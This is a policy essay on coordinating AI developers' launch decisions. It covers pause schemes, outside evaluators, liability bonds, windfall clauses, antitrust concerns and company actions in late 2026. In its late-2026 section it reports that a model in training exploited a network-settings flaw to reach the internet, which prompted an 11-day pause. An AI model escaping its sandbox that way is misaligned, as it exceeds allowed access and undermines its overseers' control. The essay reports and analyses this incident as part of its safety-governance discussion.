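Sharing safety results among developers reduces honest errors about whether an AI is ready. When one developer finds a failure, the others can use it to correct their own estimates, so the highest estimate of safety is less likely to be far above the rest. Sharing results does little to change the decision of a developer that already knows the risk and accepts it.

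A joint pause can address both problems. It gives developers time to compare evidence, and if everyone keeps to it, no developer falls behind. The usual precedent is the 1974–75 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, described earlier. The researchers competed for discoveries, but most were academics, and the biotechnology industry based on the technique barely existed. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, their enmity was low. AI companies have investors, far higher costs and products that compete directly, so the moratorium is stronger evidence that experts can agree on a danger than that commercial rivals will pause.

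In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place. The scheme might rely on public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor, or law.

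If all developers agree to stop when any one of them reports a dangerous result, a developer has less to lose by reporting one, because its rivals won't overtake it. But the most alarming result then decides for everyone, so the rule favors false alarms over false reassurance. If each of five developers' tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm about 23 percent of the time. A quick check by other evaluators could catch most of these. A developer may still avoid looking for failures that would stop its work, so someone else needs to choose the tests.

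Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the prize or the losses. This holds in his model, where the rival launches regardless. In Abraham and colleagues' model, however, a pause can work without changing any payoff if the shared danger is great enough and each side can see that the other has stopped.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator that judged every developer's system could replace several separate decisions with one. Like the fixed decider in the earlier comparison of rules, it would prevent the most optimistic developer from deciding the outcome for everyone. A majority vote of several independent evaluators would be even more accurate. This works only if the evaluators can stop a launch or the developers agree in advance to accept their verdict. If the evaluators only publish a report, each developer can still act on its own estimate.

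With a single evaluator, any flaw in its tests affects every system it approves, and a developer can learn to pass those tests. Several evaluators with different methods would share fewer errors, but if a developer could pick the one that gave it the best result, the optimizer's curse would return.

Evaluators can also verify that rivals have paused. Tan expects verification to calm a race while everyone is far from success, because a leader that knows it has time can be careful. Near the end he expects the reverse, because a developer that learns its rival is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining verification with some way of sharing the prize.

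### Liability and a shared prize

Tan proposes making a developer post a large sum before it launches, so that it would lose more than its rival in a catastrophe. The developer must post the money beforehand because a court couldn't collect it after an extinction. In his equations, the developer loses the sum if its system proves misaligned, and the sum must be at least twice the loss that each player would suffer, or 20 in the example with a loss of 10. With a sum of 20, the developer would launch only for a prize of at least 6.25, the same threshold that a planner looking after both players would choose.

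Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Smaller sums would still raise the threshold, and the full amount might be affordable for survivable disasters.

In his practical version, unlike in the equations, the developer forfeits the money if it launches without an independent safety certificate, whatever happens afterwards. A guaranteed penalty of 4 has the same effect on an uncertified launch as a 20 percent chance of losing 20, and it also works on a developer that misjudges its own system. If the true risk is 20 percent but the developer believes it is 2 percent, it expects to lose only 0.4 from a penalty of 20 that depends on the outcome, but still expects to lose 4 from the fixed penalty. A certified launch carries no penalty, so safety then depends on whether the certificate is right. This kind of liability can restrain a developer that is racing,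 but the evaluators have to deal with honest error.

Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of being first instead of increasing the penalty for it. In Tan's model, the player that doesn't launch should receive 40 percent of the prize when the loss is 10, and about 49 percent when it is 100. At an even split nobody gains by launching first, since the other player gets the same half without the burden of launching. Tan regards some excess delay as a useful margin of safety, because the benefits can still arrive later. But if Bostrom is right about the deaths that a superintelligence could prevent, later success wouldn't reverse those that occurred during the delay. Developers that shared everything equally might each wait for another to launch, even when V* was positive.

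Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a shared prize to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed in 2020, developers promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so that without a clause the leader's safety is only 0.3. If all the firms pledge 80 percent of the prize to good causes, and each values a donated unit at 0.6, a safe win is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 to the winner and 0.48 to the others.

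If the leader takes every precaution, the runner-up can overtake it only by accepting a 30 percent risk. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be 0.7 × 0.68, slightly less than the 0.48 it gets by losing, so it has no reason to try. The leader can therefore be fully safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.68 and the runner-up's from 0 to 0.48, so both gain from a clause that gives most of the prize away.

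Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of cases, most of all when the race is dangerous. They also find that firms seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up profits while a rival keeps its own.

The main difficulty with a windfall clause is enforcement, because the winning developer might become powerful enough to ignore a court. Profits are also easier to share than control, and a promise of money may do little to reassure a government that fears domination by a rival. Nor would the clause make a developer more cautious if it mistakenly believed its system was already safe, because it would see no further precautions to take.

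### Competition law

Some of these agreements could be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule, with an exemption for some agreements that benefit consumers. A promise among leading companies to delay their next products resembles a cartel's promise to limit supply, whatever its purpose. Alaga and Schuett list antitrust law among the obstacles to coordinated pausing.

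Leading companies have already been accused of slowing AI progress. In September 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* linked to another Business Today story about these accusations, under a headline that began "AI safety or market control?" A safety agreement among a few large companies could both prevent a reckless launch and keep smaller rivals out.

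The legal risk depends on how developers coordinate. Sharing safety test results is easier to defend than sharing launch dates or plans for the next model, and the race model gives a separate reason for caution about sharing those dates and plans. Each company can also set its own public standard for pausing without making an agreement with the others. The clearest solution is a law that requires the pause, because companies that obey it have not made a private bargain, and it can also cover a developer that would have refused to join one.

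### What developers did and proposed in late 2026

The clearest cases of restraint in late 2026 were decisions by individual companies. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in its network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, presents this pause and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of the company pacing its own development. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release.

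Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its own pause, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

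These pauses bound only the companies that made them, which could end them at any time. They were also short compared with the year of further work in the earlier examples. They count against the strongest reading of Tan's model, in which a developer in a close race never holds back. But a brief pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead, so these pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do with a system it expected to be decisive.

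Meanwhile, in the September statement that Business Today describes, OpenAI called for international standards to solve collective action problems, in which choices that are sensible for each party leave everyone worse off. It also said that nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement until this can be done safely.

At the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. One aim, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, is to keep careful companies from losing out commercially. OpenAI added that it would be better to give up superintelligence than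 to risk losing control of humanity's future. A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed legislation on how fast companies develop the most advanced systems.

The OpenAI proposal mainly addresses the race between developers. If no developer could pass a threshold without proof of safety, a careful one would lose less by taking its time. That would work only if others could check whether a system had reached the threshold, which the proposed measure makes difficult. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a system much more capable without moving it toward the threshold. OpenAI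 published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

Neither OpenAI's proposed limits nor Amodei's proposed legislation bound anyone. A law would bind every developer it covered, whereas OpenAI left open who would enforce its limits and what role governments would play. If each developer judged whether its own safeguards were adequate, a shared threshold would only determine when they had to do so. They would still reach separate conclusions, and the most optimistic developer could go ahead. The threshold would combine their estimates only if each developer had to submit its evidence to a common body, or to the other developers, and accept the resulting decision.
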